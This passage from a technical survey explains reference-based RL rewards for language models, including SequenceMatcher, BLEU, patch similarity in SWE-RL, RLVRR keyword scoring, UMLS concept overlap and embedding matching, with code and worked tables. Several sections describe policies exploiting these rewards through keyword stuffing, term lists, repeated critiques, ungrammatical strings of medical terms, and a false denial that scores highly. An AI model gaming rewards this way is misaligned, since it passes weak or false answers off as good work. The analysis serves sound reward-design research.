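The blocks always form a common subsequence, but not necessarily the longest one, because the program never changes a block after choosing it. In an example from the Python documentation, comparing "tide" with "diet" returns 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" returns 0.5. In the first comparison, every possible block is one letter long, and the tie-breaking rule picks the "t" at the start of "tide". That "t" is the last letter of "diet", so nothing else can match on either side of it. The LCS has two letters in either order. A reward function should at least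 pass the reference as the same argument every time.

Another default setting can change scores in long answers. Once a sequence has 200 items or more, SequenceMatcher treats an item as junk if its repeats make up over 1% of the sequence. In a 300-word reference, this applies to any word that occurs five times or more. If the program compares characters instead of words, it applies to most of the alphabet. The option `autojunk=False` turns the rule off:

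```python
from difflib import SequenceMatcher

def similarities(reference, rollouts):
    matcher = SequenceMatcher(None, autojunk=False)
    matcher.set_seq2(reference.lower().split())
    scores = []
    for text in rollouts:
        matcher.set_seq1(text.lower().split())
        scores.append(matcher.ratio())
    return scores
```

Setting the reference once as the second sequence also saves time, because the class reuses its analysis of that sequence. The function splits on spaces, so "vessels." with a full stop would not match "vessels". A real program should remove punctuation first.

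These are the scores for the three rollouts about the drug:

| Rollout | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed | SequenceMatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...widens vessels and lowers blood pressure" | Yes | 0.625 | 0 | 0.369 | 0.625 |
| "...raises blood pressure by widening vessels" | No | 0.875 | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.875 |
| "...reduces blood pressure by widening vessels" | Yes | 0.875 | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.875 |

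Choosing a different overlap score does not solve the problem with "raises". BLEU penalizes the paraphrase more because it requires adjacent words to match, and SequenceMatcher gives exactly the same scores as ROUGE-L in these examples.

### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards in 2015

Reinforcement learning on these scores predates today's language models. Ranzato and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained text generators directly on BLEU and on ROUGE-2, which measures recall over pairs of adjacent words. They saw two problems with ordinary word-by-word training. The model was not trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. It was also trained to predict single words but evaluated on whole outputs, using BLEU or ROUGE.

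Their method, MIXER, rewarded the model at the end of each sequence it wrote, based on overlap with the reference. It used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a sampled output more probable when its reward is above an estimate of the expected reward. A model that begins by choosing words at random would almost never earn a useful score, so MIXER started with word-by-word training and gradually used reinforcement learning for more of each sequence. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up by Bahdanau and colleagues that used an actor-critic algorithm, which, like PPO, needs a second network.

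Interest in this line of work then declined. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier attempts to use n-gram scores as rewards suffered from unstable training and degraded output quality. Many researchers also considered n-gram matching too crude for open-ended text, and reward models trained on human preferences gave them an alternative.

Ranzato and colleagues chose BLEU and ROUGE as rewards because their models would be evaluated on those scores. Chang and colleagues instead use BLEU as a substitute for quality and evaluate the trained model in other ways. Their finding that BLEU, with good references, agrees with people's preferences nearly as often as a large reward model does encouraged them to try this. Their policies are also pretrained models that already write fluent text, which removes much of the difficulty that MIXER's gradual schedule addressed.

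### Rewarding similarity to a human patch

In software repair, researchers had another reason to use overlap. The proper test of a patch (a set of changes to code) is to run the project with the patch applied, but this is slow, and many projects do not come with an environment in which their code will run. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the policy's patch with the one that human developers had accepted.

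Their data came from pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. Each prompt contained a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some that needed no change. A program converted the policy's edits into a standard patch format and calculated the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{SequenceMatcher ratio} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

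The policy was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training ran for 1,600 GRPO steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, so the program scored about 820,000 rollouts without running any of the patches.

The trained model fixed 41.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses software tests to decide whether a patch works. Wei and colleagues reported this as the best result at that time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. It depended on generating 500 patches for each issue and using tests to select one. With 20 patches per issue, the figure was 33.6%. A simpler comparison gives each model the files that need changing and allows one attempt:

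| Model | Correct format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After training with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model came from better formatting. The original model produced a usable edit for only 12.2% of the issues, but it fixed 44% of those, while the trained model fixed 36% of the issues for which it produced a usable edit. This does not show that training made repairs worse, because the two percentages cover different issues and the original model may have managed the format mainly on easy ones. The comparison with SFT is more informative because both trained models had nearly the same format rate, and the model trained with the similarity reward scored 5.2 points higher. Their training data was not identical, however, since the SFT model learned from synthetic solutions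 based on the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

Training on patch similarity did not damage the model's other abilities. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the gain was only 2.8 points when the graders also accepted answers in a different format.

Wei and colleagues then replaced the graded similarity with a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the human one and 0 for any other patch in the right format. The two runs reached similar format accuracy, but the graded reward produced better repairs. In the exact-match run, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training because the policy rarely reproduced a human patch exactly.

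With an exact-match reward, if no patch in a group is identical to the reference, only format errors can make the rewards differ, so a policy that no longer makes them learns nothing from that group. A graded score still distinguishes a patch that changes the right line in a slightly different way from one that edits the wrong function.

The graded reward has a related weakness, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A patch that fixes the bug equally well by a different method gets a low score because its text differs from the human developer's patch. This may discourage the policy from trying solutions the developer did not choose.

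### Low similarity as a noisy signal

If two patches look different, their similarity score may be a poor guide to which is better. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model with two kinds of similarity score. The lexical score, following Wei and colleagues, compared the text of the generated patch with that of the human patch. For the semantic score, they used a much larger language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, as a judge with a reference answer. They asked it whether the two patches were equivalent and used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

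Both versions gave −1 to a patch that the program could not parse, 0 to one that left the code unchanged, and 1 to one identical to the human patch. Wang and colleagues also ran each version with a cut-off that changed any reward below 0.5 to 0. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed, averaged over four attempts. In one setting, the prompt contained the files that needed changing, and in the other, it contained four files chosen by a search system, which might miss some of those files.

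| Reward | Cut-off at 0.5 | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Lexical | No | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Lexical | Yes | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic | No | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic | Yes | 42.9 | 42.1 |

The cut-off helped the lexical reward and slightly hurt the semantic one. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity below 0.5 gives unreliable guidance, while semantic similarity remains useful at low values. This explanation is plausible, but the cut-off changed these averages by at most 0.4 percentage points, equivalent to two issues out of 500. The share of issues fixed in at least one of the four attempts supports the lexical cut-off somewhat more strongly, rising by 1.0 and 1.2 points in the two settings. No training run was repeated to show how much the results vary by chance.

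The same table is fairly encouraging for lexical rewards. In both settings, the lexical score without a cut-off produced about 69% of the improvement that the semantic score did, and it did not need a 72-billion-parameter judge to read every patch.

A cut-off also changes which rollouts GRPO reinforces. Suppose four patches have similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. Their advantages are about −1.24, −0.58, +0.41 and +1.40. With a cut-off at 0.5, the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, and the advantages become −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, so the patch at 0.45 is discouraged instead of slightly encouraged. If all four were below 0.5, the group would provide no signal. This can happen often early in training, because Wang and colleagues selected difficult prompts on which fewer than four of eight sampled responses had exceeded 0.5.

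### From code to prose

A graded reward very likely works better than exact matching for prose too, because good answers vary even more in wording than working code patches do.

It is less certain that higher overlap means a better answer. Both studies of code rewarded similarity but used software tests for the final evaluation, so the improvements are evidence that rewarding similarity led the policy towards patches that work. This happened even though code has a version of the "raises" problem, because changing "<" to ">" alters one character and can reverse what a program does. Training can still succeed despite such errors if, across many prompts, the rollouts closer to the reference are usually better. A patch that resembles the human one probably changes the right lines, because the bug report and the surrounding code leave few sensible places to make the change. The relationship between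 overlap and quality is probably weaker in prose, because a good explanation can start from a different point, use another example and still answer the question.

The cut-off of 0.5 should not be reused for prose. Chang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better response, which has a heading for each language and the right figure of 6.1 billion, gets a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other gets 0.10. BLEU scores run lower than SequenceMatcher ratios, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a cut-off of 0.5 would set both rewards to zero and erase the correct preference between them. A better starting point for the cut-off would be the scores that rollouts get against reference answers to unrelated prompts, since overlap at that level comes mostly from common words.

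## Keyword coverage

ROUGE-L and BLEU count every word of the reference answer, although a good response needs only a few of them. For example, an explanation of Facebook's name change almost has to include "Meta", while words like "furthermore" are optional. A program can therefore check for a short list of required terms and ignore the rest of the text. The simplest such score is keyword coverage, the share of required terms that appear anywhere in the rollout. A rollout with two of three terms scores 0.67.

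RLVRR also uses keywords for its content reward but scores them more strictly. When Jiang and colleagues tried plain coverage instead, the trained model did no better than with no content reward.

### From a reference answer to keywords

GPT-4o-mini prepared the keywords before training, in two steps. Given only the question, it first listed the key points that an answer must address. For the question of why Facebook changed its name, one key point might be the new name and its date, and another the company's reasons. Then, given the question, key points and reference answer, it picked keywords from the reference for each key point. Each keyword could be at most two words long, such as "October 2021". On average, the keywords made up about 15% of the reference.

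Having the model list the key points without seeing the reference helps keep incidental material out of the reward. If the reference mentions Facebook's share price in passing, no key point covers it, so "share price" should not become a keyword. The model may also list a key point that the reference never addresses. That point has no keywords, so the scoring program needs a rule for it.

Each prompt has three reference answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini, and the model extracts keywords from each one separately. If all three contain the same mistake, such as a wrong date, the reward is higher for rollouts that repeat it.

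The filter that ran each reference through its own checks does little to test the keywords. A reference compared with itself gets a content score of 1 on any key point for which the program finds at least one keyword, even if the model chose that keyword badly.

### The ordered score

For each key point, the program searches the reference and the rollout for that point's keywords. It records every match in order of appearance, including repeats, which gives a sequence K_z for the reference and K_y for the rollout. It then finds the longest common subsequence of the two, treating each keyword as one item, and divides its length by that of the longer sequence. The content reward is the average over the M key points:

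$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m),\ \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

With several references, the program scores the rollout against each and keeps the highest score for each key point:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_i \left[ \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_{z_i}^m, K_{y_i}^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_{z_i}^m),\ \text{len}(K_{y_i}^m)\big)} \right]$$

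A rollout can therefore match one reference on the date and another on the reasons. Covering the key points in a different order from the reference usually doesn't lower its score, because the program compares keyword order only within each point. ROUGE-L would lower the score of a response that reordered whole sentences.

Dividing by the longer sequence gives the smaller of precision and recall. Missing keywords lower recall, and repeated keywords lower precision. Words outside the list affect neither, so a rollout can add any amount of other text without lowering its content reward.

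This program computes the score with the `lcs_length` function from the previous section:

```python
import re

def matches(keywords, text):
    if not keywords:
        return []
    terms = sorted((k.lower() for k in keywords), key=len, reverse=True)
    pattern = r"\b(" + "|".join(re.escape(t) for t in terms) + r")\b"
    return re.findall(pattern, text.lower())

def content_reward(key_points, rollout):
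    scores = []
    for versions in key_points:
        options = []
        for keywords, reference in versions:   # one pair per reference
            z = matches(keywords, reference)
            y = matches(keywords, rollout)
            if z:
                options.append(lcs_length(z, y) / max(len(z), len(y)))
        if options:
            scores.append(max(options))
    return sum(scores) / len(scores) if scores else 0.0
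```

The `\b` marks require a word boundary on each side of a keyword. Without them, the program would count "meta" as a match when the rollout contained only "metaverse". The program sorts the terms by length so that it tries "Meta Platforms" before "Meta" when both are on the list. It skips key points that have no keywords in any reference.

### A false answer with all the right keywords

Suppose one key point covers the new name, its date and the plans behind it. The reference contains "Meta", "October 2021" and "metaverse" once each, in that order. Three rollouts might read:

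- **Concise:** "Facebook became Meta in October 2021."
- **Stuffed:** "Metaverse, Meta, October 2021, Meta, metaverse, October 2021."
- **False:** "Facebook never became Meta. In October 2021 it only released a game called the metaverse."

| Rollout | Plain coverage | Advantage | Ordered score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.67 | −1.41 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Stuffed | 1.00 | +0.71 | 0.50 | −1.07 |
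| False | 1.00 | +0.71 | 1.00 | +1.34 |

The stuffed rollout contains all three keywords in the right order, so the LCS has length 3, but it has six matches and scores 3/6. Plain coverage would reinforce this list of terms and discourage the only true sentence. The ordered score ranks those two rollouts correctly, but GRPO now reinforces the false answer more strongly than under plain coverage.

The false answer gets full marks because "never" is not a keyword. Keyword scoring ignores every word outside the list, so a denial does not lower the score. Under ROUGE-L, a rollout about blood pressure at least lost one match when it used "raises" instead of "lowers".

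Models do write answers like this. The four published answers on whether Facebook changed its name came from models that Jiang and colleagues had trained from the same base model in different ways. Scored against the three keywords above, the answers come out as follows:

| Training | True? | Keywords found, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | Meta | 0.33 |
| BLEU reward | No | October 2021 | 0.33 |
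| Learned reward model | No | Meta, October 2021, Meta | 0.67 |
| RLVRR | Yes | Meta, October 2021, metaverse, Meta | 0.75 |

The RLVRR answer rightly scores highest, but the denial in the third row scores twice as high as the short, true SFT answer, which gives only the year and so misses "October 2021". If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the denial would have an advantage of about +0.77 and the SFT answer about −0.99. The keyword list is invented for this example, and a real list might contain terms that the denial lacks.

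A list of forbidden words would not reliably solve the problem. Penalising "did not" would catch some denials but also penalise the true statement that Meta did not rename Instagram. Checking the meaning of each sentence is more promising. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) combines coverage of required points with a test that fails any response in which a judge finds an unsupported or contradictory sentence. The judge would have to read every rollout, which a keyword score avoids.

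### Did order or repetition matter?

Jiang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B-Base, changing one part of the content reward each time. Except where noted in the table, each run used three references, the ordered score and the style reward. Results are averages over the same five benchmarks as in the style experiments.

| Content reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full version | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
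| Keywords extracted in one step | 30.2 |
| 15% of words, chosen by TF-IDF | 27.4 |
| 30% of words, chosen by TF-IDF | 27.2 |
| 15% of words, chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Plain coverage instead of LCS | 17.8 |

Plain coverage lowered the average by 13.3 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to coverage ignoring the order of the keywords and to the policy learning to write very long responses that contained more of them. A true-or-false length test in the style reward does little to prevent such long responses, because a response that already fails the test loses no more reward by getting longer and may gain another keyword.

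The experiment does not establish which of the two explanations is right, because replacing the LCS score with coverage removed both the order requirement and the penalty for repeats. Two other scores would separate these effects. One divides the LCS by the length of K_z alone, which keeps the order requirement without penalising repeats. The other takes the smaller of each keyword's counts in the two texts, adds these up and divides by the length of the longer sequence, which penalises repeats without requiring an order.

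The table shows all four scores for the earlier rollouts and two new ones. "Date first" is the true and complete sentence "In October 2021 Facebook became Meta to reflect its work on the metaverse." "Term list" is "Instagram, metaverse, WhatsApp, October 2021, Oculus, Meta."

| Rollout | Plain coverage | Order only | Repeats only | Both (RLVRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
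| Date first | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Stuffed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Term list | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| False | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the reward only requires keywords to appear in a set order, a policy can satisfy it through repetition, because a list of three keywords written three times contains them in every possible order. If the reward only penalizes repeats, the policy can still name every related term once. Either behavior could explain the long outputs that Jiang and colleagues describe.

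Some evidence from other work supports the penalty for repeats. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. With a reward based on recall, it wrote too many critiques. An F-score, which also counts precision, worked better at first, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques. The researchers then told the language model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) also reports long lists of emotion words under a reward that did not penalize extra ones. Neither failure involved order, but this does not show that order is unimportant for RLVRR.

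The order requirement can also lower the score of a complete answer. The date-first sentence contains everything in the reference but scores the same as the concise answer, which leaves out the metaverse. With three references, one of them may also put the date first, and the sentence would then score 1.

The penalty for repeats depends on how often the reference repeats a keyword. If the reference uses "Meta" three times, K_z has five items, three of which are "Meta". A rollout that writes "Meta" once and then "the company" matches only three items and scores 0.6. To avoid rewarding repetition, a designer could keep only the first occurrence of each keyword in K_z and still count every match in the rollout, although that would penalise natural repetition in longer answers.

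For a new project, the two intermediate scores are worth testing before training. The repeats-only version suits advice and explanation better, because facts there rarely have one natural order, but it needs another way to stop lists of terms from scoring well.

### Choosing the keywords

The content reward worked fairly well even with random keywords. For this run, Jiang and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and drew 15% of the words at random. The trained model scored 27.0, 8.9 points above the run with no content reward. The full version scored 13.0 points above that same run, so random keywords with the ordered score produced about two thirds of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching any sample of the reference's content words, essential or not.

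TF-IDF, an older statistical method, gives higher scores to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. It did only 0.4 points better than random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Rare words are not always important. For example, in an explanation of Facebook's new name, TF-IDF might rank "immersive" above "name".

Raising the share of TF-IDF keywords from 15% to 30% lowered the average from 27.4 to 27.2. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that keyword quality matters more than quantity. The difference is too small to show that more keywords do harm, but the result gives no reason to use more.

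GPT-4o-mini chose better keywords than either method. When it picked keywords directly from the reference, without listing key points, it scored 30.2, which is 2.8 points above TF-IDF. That gap is probably the fairest estimate of what its choice of words contributes, since TF-IDF doesn't use key points either. Listing key points first added another 0.9 points. Three quarters of that gain came from IFEval, and the score on Arena-Hard did not change. Perhaps the key points helped because the model drew them from the question, where explicit instructions like those in IFEval appear, but this is a guess.

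The two extra references added only 0.4 points but accounted for over half the cost of preparing the data. A project with a limited budget could start with one reference per prompt and spend the savings on more prompts or on checking the keywords by hand.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o-mini with an open model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, and the average fell to 28.9. Llama3 wrote both the references and the keywords, so either could have caused the drop.

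### Matching concepts instead of words

The program gives no credit for the same idea in other words, however well a model chooses the keywords. "Oct. 2021" does not match "October 2021", and "heart attack" does not match "myocardial infarction". A simple remedy is to have a language model write a few alternative forms of each keyword before training. The program then treats every form as the same keyword.

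The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links the various names for each medical concept to one identifier. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share an identifier, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin have different ones. A program can convert the model's answer and the reference answer to sets of identifiers and measure their overlap.

Researchers used keyword coverage to evaluate outputs before they used it as a reward. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark for writing notes from doctors' conversations with patients, includes MEDCON, an F-score over the UMLS concepts in the generated and reference notes. *DocLens* (2023) gives an example in which the output with fewer matching medical terms covered more of the reference's individual claims, so sharing more concepts does not always mean conveying more of the content.

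Radiologists' reports provided the first rewards of a similar kind. According to *FigEx2* (2026), Delbrouck and colleagues introduced one in 2022 that compares the clinical entities in a generated report with those in the reference. It uses RadGraph, a system that extracts findings and body parts from a report together with the relations between them. This allows stricter matching than a set of concepts does. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three such scores:

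$$R_{\text{RG}} = \frac{1}{3} \left( \text{RG}_{\text{simple}} + \text{RG}_{\text{partial}} + \text{RG}_{\text{complete}} \right)$$

The simple score compares the text and label of each entity. The partial score also checks whether the entity has a relation to another one, and the complete score compares the type of relation and the entity at the other end. If the reference report places a nodule in the left lung and the rollout places it in the right lung, the word "nodule" matches under the simple score but not under the complete score, because it is related to a different location.

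RadGraph still compares entities as strings. *EditGRPO* (2025), which edits a policy's radiology reports during training, performed slightly worse with RadGraph than with an extractor that can recognise entities of similar meaning. The paper attributes the difference to RadGraph's lack of concept identifiers, which makes matching sensitive to wording.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that training on the RadGraph F-score led to very short reports and improved only that score. *REVA-PO* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a policy can raise the score by stringing medical terms together without grammar, and obtained better results on other metrics by training with BLEU. An F-score penalizes both omissions and additions, but it does not measure whether a few correct terms form a useful report.

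### Concept overlap for medical questions

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, applied the UMLS approach to question answering. Their program extracts the set of concepts in the rollout, C_gen, and the set in the reference answer, C_gold, and computes the F-score of the two:

$$R_{\text{concept}} = \frac{2\,|C_{\text{gen}} \cap C_{\text{gold}}|}{|C_{\text{gen}}| + |C_{\text{gold}}|}$$

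Suppose the reference is "Give heparin for the heart attack." The rollout "Give warfarin for the heart attack" names the wrong drug, while "Give heparin for the myocardial infarction" is right. ROUGE-L scores the wrong answer higher, at 0.83 against 0.67. If the program recognises one drug and one condition in each text, concept overlap reverses the ranking, giving the wrong answer 0.5 and the right one 1.

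The score depends only on which concepts appear. A rollout that names the two correct concepts and eight others scores 0.33, so listing many possible drugs lowers the score. Repeating a drug has no effect, because a set contains each concept once. Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that a response with all the right entities in a nonsensical order would still score well. The score also ignores negation, so "Do not give heparin for the heart attack" would score 1.

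They therefore combined the overlap with two other scores:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{concept}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The consistency score penalises repeated phrases and padding. The judge is a frozen copy of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. It considers clinical accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety, and returns a probability for each grade from 0 to 5. The program converts these probabilities to a reward by measuring how spread out they are:

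$$R_{\text{judge}} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 6} \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Tanna and Jindal describe this as rewarding distributions concentrated on high grades, but the grades do not appear in the formula. If the judge were certain that a response deserved 0, the reward would be 1. If the judge were evenly divided between 4 and 5, the reward would be about 0.61. Either the published formula is incomplete or this reward measures the judge's certainty instead of the quality of the answer.

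The training data came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. The policy had to write the answer itself, and the reference was the text of the correct option, which is often only a few words long. If the reference contains one concept, a rollout that names it along with three others scores 0.4, so the reward favours short answers more than it would if the references were long explanations.

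The table shows results for Phi-3-mini on 500 test questions. Token F1 is an F-score over the words the response shares with the reference. Results for the trained models are averages over three runs. The runs with a single main signal also kept the small consistency score.

| Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| SFT | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| Concept overlap | 0.592 | 0.143 |
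| Judge | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Judge and concept overlap | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Concept overlap alone improved exact match by only about 3 points over the untrained model and did much worse than SFT, which uses the same reference answers. The combination did best, 3.3 points above the judge alone. Tanna and Jindal credit the concept score with catching wrong entities, such as penicillin G in place of ceftriaxone, but do not report how many such errors each model made.

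The improvements in exact match are uncertain according to the paper's own statistical tests. The combination's lead over SFT is about 10 of the 500 questions, and a test on the paired answers gave p = 0.41. For its lead over the judge alone, p was 0.18. Differences this large could easily arise from the choice of test questions. The standard deviations across the three runs were at most 0.007 in this experiment, but every run used the same questions, so they measure variation in training and don't show how much the results depend on that choice.

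The gain in Token F1 over SFT is statistically clearer, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09, but it is hard to interpret. Tanna and Jindal define exact match as reproducing the reference answer word for word. Such a response has a Token F1 of 1, so the average Token F1 must be at least the exact-match rate, yet it is far lower in every row. The exact-match measure probably counts any response that contains the reference answer. If so, shorter responses could account for much of the gain. A 13-word response that contains a one-word reference has a Token F1 of 0.14, and a 9-word response has 0.20.

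Errors in finding the concepts weaken the reward further. On a labelled sample of clinical text, the software that links words to UMLS had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67, so it missed a third of the concepts. If it missed them independently in the rollout and the reference, it would find a shared concept in both only about 45% of the time. That rate should be higher when the wording is identical, because the software tends to treat the same phrase the same way, so the reward again partly favours rollouts that use the reference's own words.

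Before training, Tanna and Jindal measured each reward's rank correlation with exact match on 500 responses from the untrained model. It was 0.38 for concept overlap, 0.31 for the judge and 0.44 for the combination. Although concept overlap correlated better than the judge, training on it alone produced a worse model than training on the judge alone. One reason they give is that incoherent responses early in training often contained no recognisable concepts, so their overlap was zero and the policy had nothing to learn from. A check on responses from one stage of training can miss this problem.

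GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration, while SFT brought the same model to 0.775, above any result from the concept reward. Tanna and Jindal blame the collapse on how their code applied the penalty for drifting from the original model, together with a batch size of one. They may be right, although the 3-billion and 3.8-billion-parameter models did not collapse under the same settings. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined reward beat SFT by 8 points of exact match, but without a separate run, it is unclear how much the concept overlap contributed.

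Tanna and Jindal suggest that the same approach could work in other fields with standard identifiers, such as statute citations in law, but they have not tried it. Everyday advice has no comparable vocabulary. Tanna and Jindal also have not tested whether a policy can learn to exploit the concept score.

### Matching whole findings

A list of concepts does not record what a response claims about them. *O²-Searcher* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares whole statements instead. Its policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, searches a collection of saved web pages and answers open-ended questions with a list of key findings. The reference answer is also a list of findings, which commercial language models condensed from web pages collected by another search agent.

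A small, fixed language model converts each finding to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program measures the similarity between every generated finding and every reference finding, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It discards pairs with a similarity below 0.75 and computes an F-score from the rest. If a rollout lists five findings, the reference lists four, and three pairs remain, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and the F-score is 0.67.

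The one-to-one rule prevents a policy from earning credit twice for one idea. If two generated findings restate the same reference finding, only one can pair with it. The other must pair with a less similar finding or with none, which lowers precision. The program can also match paraphrases that share no keywords. However, embeddings often place a statement close to its denial, so a finding that Facebook never changed its name might match the finding that it did.

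This factual score has a weight of only 0.2 in the total reward for open-ended questions. A format score has a weight of 0.4, as does a score for the variety of the search queries. The format score is

$$0.5\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{err}}}{n}\right) + 0.5\,(1 - s)^{1.5} - 3\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{unique}}}{n}\right)$$

where n is the number of findings, n_err is the number with incorrect formatting, s measures how similar the findings are to one another, and n_unique is the number of distinct ones. If one of five findings is a duplicate, the last term takes away 0.6. After weighting, this costs the response 0.24, more than it could gain from a perfect factual score.

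Mei and colleagues tested whether the extra scores helped. Training on the factual score alone gave an average F-score of 0.171 on the 60 test questions. Adding the format score raised this to 0.229, and adding the query score raised it to 0.252. The policy therefore matched the reference findings better when other scores made up most of its reward. Training on the factual score alone was also less stable, which may partly explain the difference.

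These F-scores use the same formula as the training reward, so an increase could partly reflect findings phrased in a way that suits the embedding model. Mei and colleagues also had a separate language model judge whether findings were equivalent. In their main comparison, the trained policy's F-score was 2.4 times that of GPT-4o-mini with the same search system (0.224 against 0.091). Under the language model's judgements, the ratio fell to 1.2 (0.435 against 0.352).

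## How closely overlap scores agree with human judgement

An overlap or keyword score can rank a false answer above a true one, and a designer can measure how often that happens before training. The test needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, a record of which response a person preferred, and a reference answer for each prompt. The program scores both responses and counts how often the preferred one gets the higher score. A tie counts as half:

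```python
def agreement(pairs, score):
    points = 0.0
    for reference, preferred, rejected in pairs:
        a = score(reference, preferred)
        b = score(reference, rejected)
        points += 1.0 if a > b else 0.5 if a == b else 0.0
    return points / len(pairs)

def word_count(reference, response):
    return len(response.split())
```

Random scores agree with people about 50% of the time. A more demanding baseline is the agreement rate from always choosing the longer response, which `agreement(pairs, word_count)` computes. A measured rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 pairs and about 3 points with 900.

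No score can reach 100% agreement with human judgement, because people disagree with each other. When two annotators compared outputs from two of the models that Chang and colleagues trained, their Cohen's kappa was 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference. If each annotator chose the two models about equally often, they agreed on about two thirds of those pairs.

### BLEU on Chatbot Arena

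Chang and colleagues ran this test on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They removed ties and conversations with very short or very long prompts or responses, then drew a random sample of about 900. The conversations have no reference answers, so they generated reference answers with nine language models. Some models refused some prompts, and dropping those prompts left 889 conversations.

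| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section for the same result. The version that Chang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, still contains both. BLEU with five references is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind the larger reward model. With 889 pairs, a 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a 3.4-point gap is borderline.

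The reward models scored each response without a reference, while BLEU used references from some of the strongest language models available at the time. BLEU's 74.2% therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the references, as the result with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows.

BLEU beats the length baseline by 9.1 percentage points in agreement with human judgement, or about 81 of the 889 pairs. The larger reward model beats that baseline by 10.5 or 12.5 points, so BLEU's gain is between 73% and 87% of the reward model's. The length baseline, which only counts words, is 15.1 points better than random choice, while BLEU is 24.2 points better.

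These totals do not show how much BLEU depends on length. Users preferred the shorter response in about 310 pairs, and a score that always favoured the longer response would be wrong on all of them. Chang and colleagues do not report BLEU's agreement on those pairs separately, but anyone repeating the test should. They did test BLEU's two parts, n-gram precision and the brevity penalty, and neither alone agreed with users as well as the full score did.

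Some of BLEU's agreement with human judgement comes from format. One prompt asked whether a promise to double or triple a client's money was fraudulent, and specified a JSON object with the keys "Reasoning" and "Final answer". Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. BLEU gave the JSON response 8.7 out of 100 and the other 2.7, matching the user's preference. A format check could have ranked them the same way without a reference answer.

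### Which references work best

BLEU can agree less with human judgement than a length baseline that only counts words if a weak model wrote the reference. With references by Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the nine models, BLEU's agreement was 4.2 points below that baseline.

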